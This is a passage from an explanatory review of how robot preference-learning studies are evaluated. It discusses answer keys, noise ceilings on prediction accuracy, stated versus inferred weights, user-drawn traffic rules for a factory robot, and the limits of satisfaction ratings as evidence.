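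Another limitation is that each participant ranked at most 50 of the thousands of behaviours in the database. A model that predicts those rankings perfectly might still pick a poor signal from the rest.

### Using a favourite as the answer key

In a second test, Dennler and colleagues used the features of the signal each person had ranked highest overall as a stand-in for that person's true weights. They measured alignment, the cosine of the angle between these weights and the learned ones. Versions of CLEA had the highest alignment in 13 of 15 comparisons.

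However, a favourite is an odd substitute for weights. Suppose a person's real weights on two features are (0.6, 0.8), and she chooses between signals with features (1.0, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5). The first scores 0.76 and the second 0.70, so the first is her favourite. If the experimenter takes (1.0, 0.2) as her true weights, a robot that learned (0.6, 0.8) exactly would get an alignment of only 0.75. A robot that learned (1.0, 0.2) would get a perfect 1, even though it weights the first feature five times as heavily as the second and she cares more about the second.

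A person's favourite signal depends on which signals are available as well as on what the person wants. Each method also has its own features, so the same favourite signal gives each method a different set of "true" weights. This may be one reason the alignment results look so much worse than the prediction results. The highest alignment any method reached, averaged over 100 comparisons, was 0.44. The two tests also used different models of the person, so their figures don't contradict each other, but they give very different impressions of how well the robot knew its users.

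### How accurate can a prediction be?

People do not always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose a person sees the same two paths many times, mixed in with other questions, and picks path B 80% of the time. A model that always predicts B will match 80% of her new answers to this question on average, and one that sometimes predicts A will do worse. If this level of consistency is typical of her answers, even a perfect model of her preferences cannot match more than 80% of them on average when it predicts from the options alone.

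A result of 78% would then be close to the best possible, though it looks mediocre compared with 100%. The limit applies only on average. A perfect model will get at least nine out of ten such questions right about 38% of the time, so a model can score higher on a short test than any model could in the long run.

To estimate the limit, the experimenter has to repeat some questions. The share of repeated questions that get the same answer both times understates the limit. Someone who picks her usual answer 80% of the time gives the same answer twice in a row only 68% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the experimenter asks every question twice and 80% of the pairs of answers match, the person picks her usual answer about 89% of the time, assuming that all the questions are equally hard, so the limit is about 89%. The repeats also need to be far enough apart that people don't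 remember what they said.

Rankings hide some of this inconsistency because a person can't put A above B and also B above A in a single ranking, though they might when answering separate questions. This may have helped the models in the CLEA study reach such high accuracy.

Ratings have a similar limit. Kharyal and colleagues show that if c is the rating a person gives a clip, μ is her average rating of it and R is the model's prediction, the expected squared error is

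E[(R − c)²] = (R − μ)² + Var(c)

The last term is the variance of her ratings, which no model can remove. If she gives a clip 3 half the time and 5 the other half, the best prediction is 4, which still has an average squared error of 1. A robot that learns her average ratings can still put the clips in the right order even if many individual ratings are off, as long as better clips get higher ratings on average.

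The kind of inconsistency matters as well as the amount. Cao and colleagues tested their method on a button-pressing task with simulated teachers. When the teacher followed the Boltzmann formula, and so made most of its mistakes on close comparisons, a robot that started with a hand-written reward succeeded 98.5% of the time. When the teacher instead reversed answers at random, the robot succeeded 98.8% of the time with 10% of answers reversed, but only 46% with 15% reversed. Only the last two figures are directly comparable, because the Boltzmann test used a different learning program. Still, a person who is undecided between two similar motions probably does less harm than one who clicks without looking, and an experimenter can't distinguish the two by measuring only overall consistency.

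### Asking people for their weights

Experimenters can also ask each person how much different goals matter to her. Bhat and colleagues (2024) had 24 people set a slider between saving health and saving time before each mission with a robot. Such a setting does not depend on the robot's inference, so experimenters can compare it with the weights the robot infers from the person's later actions.

The comparison is less direct than it sounds because a participant's choices may not match the weight she sets. Suppose the penalty for a decision is w × (health points lost) + (1 − w) × (seconds spent), and she sets w to 0.7. A precaution takes 10 seconds and prevents an average loss of 5 health points. By her own setting, it adds 0.3 × 10 = 3 to the penalty for time and removes 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 for lost health, so she should take it. If she keeps refusing it, the robot will infer that 5w is less than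 10(1 − w), which puts w below about 0.67 instead of at the 0.7 she set.

The robot may have made a mistake, but her refusal could have other explanations. She may have chosen 0.7 to mean only that health matters more than time, without working out how many seconds a health point is worth. She may think the danger is smaller than the robot's calculation assumes, in which case the robot has misread her beliefs rather than her priorities. She may also have changed her mind once the mission began, and having her set the slider again before each mission would help reveal that. A single refusal is also weak evidence, because under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, a person whose w really is 0.7 refuses this precaution 38% of the time.

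The meaning of a setting also depends on the units, as it did for the weights on the mug's tilt and distance. Participants would need practice with the scale, or a few examples of what each position implies, before the experimenter could treat their settings as weights.

A more basic objection is that if people could state their weights accurately enough to provide an answer key, the robot could ask for them instead of inferring them. Inference is most useful when people can't put their preferences into numbers, which is also when the numbers they give are least reliable as a standard. If the stated and inferred weights agree, that is good evidence for both, but if they differ, the experimenter needs a third source, such as the person's choices in a new mission, to decide which is closer to what the person wants.

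### Rules that people later let the robot break

People can also state what they want as rules. In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people to draw traffic rules for a transport robot on a map of a simulated factory. Participants could draw one-way and two-way roads, areas to avoid and areas with a speed limit. Each drew between 10 and 38 rules, with a median of 21.

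The robot at first treated these rules as almost unbreakable. Participants then made up to 20 choices, each between the current path for a journey and an alternative. The screen listed each path's duration and the rules it broke. The robot gave each rule a weight, which was the number of seconds a path had to save before breaking the rule was acceptable. Suppose the path that obeys every rule takes 60 seconds and a shortcut through an area to avoid takes 45. If the participant accepts the shortcut, the weight on crossing that area is at most 15 seconds. If she later refuses the same crossing on a journey where it saves only 8 seconds, the weight is at least 8. After the last choice, the robot used the largest weights that fitted all of each participant's answers.

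Of the 31 participants, 30 accepted at least one alternative. People chose the alternative in 44% of the comparisons and accepted at least one on 62% of the journeys they saw. These direct counts of people's decisions show that the rules they wrote down were a poor guide to what they would accept once they saw the downside of following them.

Wilde and colleagues conclude that participants had not realised how much their rules would slow the robot down. The data fit this explanation, since people who drew more rules accepted alternatives on more of the journeys, and this pattern disappeared among the ten participants who had used the system before. But the screen displayed the durations, and the program looked for comparisons with the largest time savings, so participants may have paid more attention to speed than they would when watching a real factory floor. Almost half of them also wanted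 to edit their rules while making the choices. Some were probably still working out what they wanted, in which case neither their rules nor their early choices could serve as a fixed standard for judging what the robot had learned.

A person who dislikes both paths still has to pick one, so their choice doesn't show that they approve of the path. The researchers asked participants which path they preferred and how acceptable each one was.

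### Journeys that participants never saw

With only 20 choices, participants may not have seen every journey the robot had to make. Their answers still affected the journeys they had not seen, because each rule had one weight for the whole map. Someone who let the robot cross an area on the way to the loading dock also made the robot more likely to cross that area on the way to the assembly line. Wilde and colleagues therefore evaluated the results on three sets of journeys: those participants had seen, all the journeys in the scenario, and all journeys between any two points on the map.

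The researchers knew what participants had chosen only for the first set. For the other two, they used the time ratio, which is the average duration of the robot's paths divided by their average duration without any traffic rules. The ratio fell from 1.81 to 1.55 across the scenario's journeys, an improvement of about 14%, and improved by about 12% across the whole map.

The time ratio measures speed, which is only part of what participants wanted. A robot that ignored all the traffic rules would have a perfect ratio of 1. The procedure also made an improvement likely, because it began with the strictest reading of the rules and could only relax them. Wilde and colleagues note that an improvement was not guaranteed, since a participant might prefer a longer path that follows one of her roads. The robot's behaviour also became slightly less predictable, because the rules left it with more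 options at each point on the map. A participant who had drawn the rules so that her colleagues would know where to expect robots might not want this.

After the last choice, the researchers could have run a simple, direct test by showing each participant a few journeys she had not seen, with the robot's new path next to the one that obeys all her rules, and asking which she preferred. If participants chose the new path about as often as they had accepted alternatives before, the learned weights would apply beyond the journeys that produced them.

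Such a test would also reveal a weakness in the learning method, which assumes that people never make mistakes. Each answer permanently rules out all the weights that contradict it. If a participant answers each question in line with her real weights 95% of the time, the chance that she gets all 20 right is 36%. So by the end, the robot would usually have ruled out her real weights, though the remaining ones might still produce paths she liked.

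### Asking people whether it worked

Ratings are the easiest substitute to collect. Wilde and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 10, how well they had specified the robot's behaviour after drawing the rules, after choosing paths, and after driving the robot themselves. The average stayed between 7.5 and 7.9. Participants felt about as successful before the robot learned from their choices as afterwards, even though they had rejected many of the paths their original rules produced.

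The people with the most complicated rules tended to give themselves lower ratings after the path choices (a correlation of −0.65), probably because they had just found out that their rules worked badly. If so, their ratings were lower because they now understood the robot better, and an experimenter could have gotten higher ratings by not showing them the alternatives.

Ratings of whether the robot understood have a related weakness. A person can feel understood because the robot reacts to her, as participants in the coffee-cup study did with a motion that the researchers had chosen for them. Asking her to predict what the robot will do next, and then checking her prediction, would be more informative. Ratings of effort measure how hard the task is for the person, which is weak evidence of how well the robot learns from her. Five of Kharyal and colleagues' eight participants completed a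 workload survey, and the average was about 2 out of 7, so rating clips was evidently easy.

Satisfaction still matters, because people will stop using a robot that annoys them even if its weights are accurate. But satisfaction is better evidence of whether they would keep the robot than of whether it has learned their objective.

### What each kind of study can offer

An experiment is closer to real use when people follow their own preferences. Participants have a reason to care about the result, and the experimenter finds out whether her list of features covers what they want. She also doesn't have to exclude anyone for disagreeing with an answer key, as happened to some people in the delivery game. Participants in the CLEA study and the traffic-rules study also had to work out what they wanted as they went, which is how most people would begin with a new robot.

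When participants follow their own preferences, the experimenter can't calculate the robot's error, even as imperfectly as she could with an assigned objective. She also can't give two groups opposite objectives and check that the robot tells them apart. Most people want fairly similar things from a robot that carries a mug, so a robot that learned only the average preference could satisfy nearly all of them.

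An experiment can combine the two methods. The experimenter could first assign participants an objective, check that they understand it, and measure how well the robot learns this known objective. The same participants could then teach the robot what they actually want, with some questions repeated to estimate how accurately their answers can be predicted at all. Good results in the first part would not guarantee good results in the second, but poor results would be a reason to doubt that participants' satisfaction in the second part shows the robot has learned their preferences.

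To test whether the robot has learned anything specific to a participant, the experimenter could show each participant two robots, one trained on her own answers and one trained on another participant's, without telling her which is which. If she prefers her own robot only about half the time, either it has learned nothing specific to her or the two participants wanted the same thing. The experimenter could make the second explanation much less likely by pairing participants who answered the same questions differently and who each repeated their own answers when asked again.
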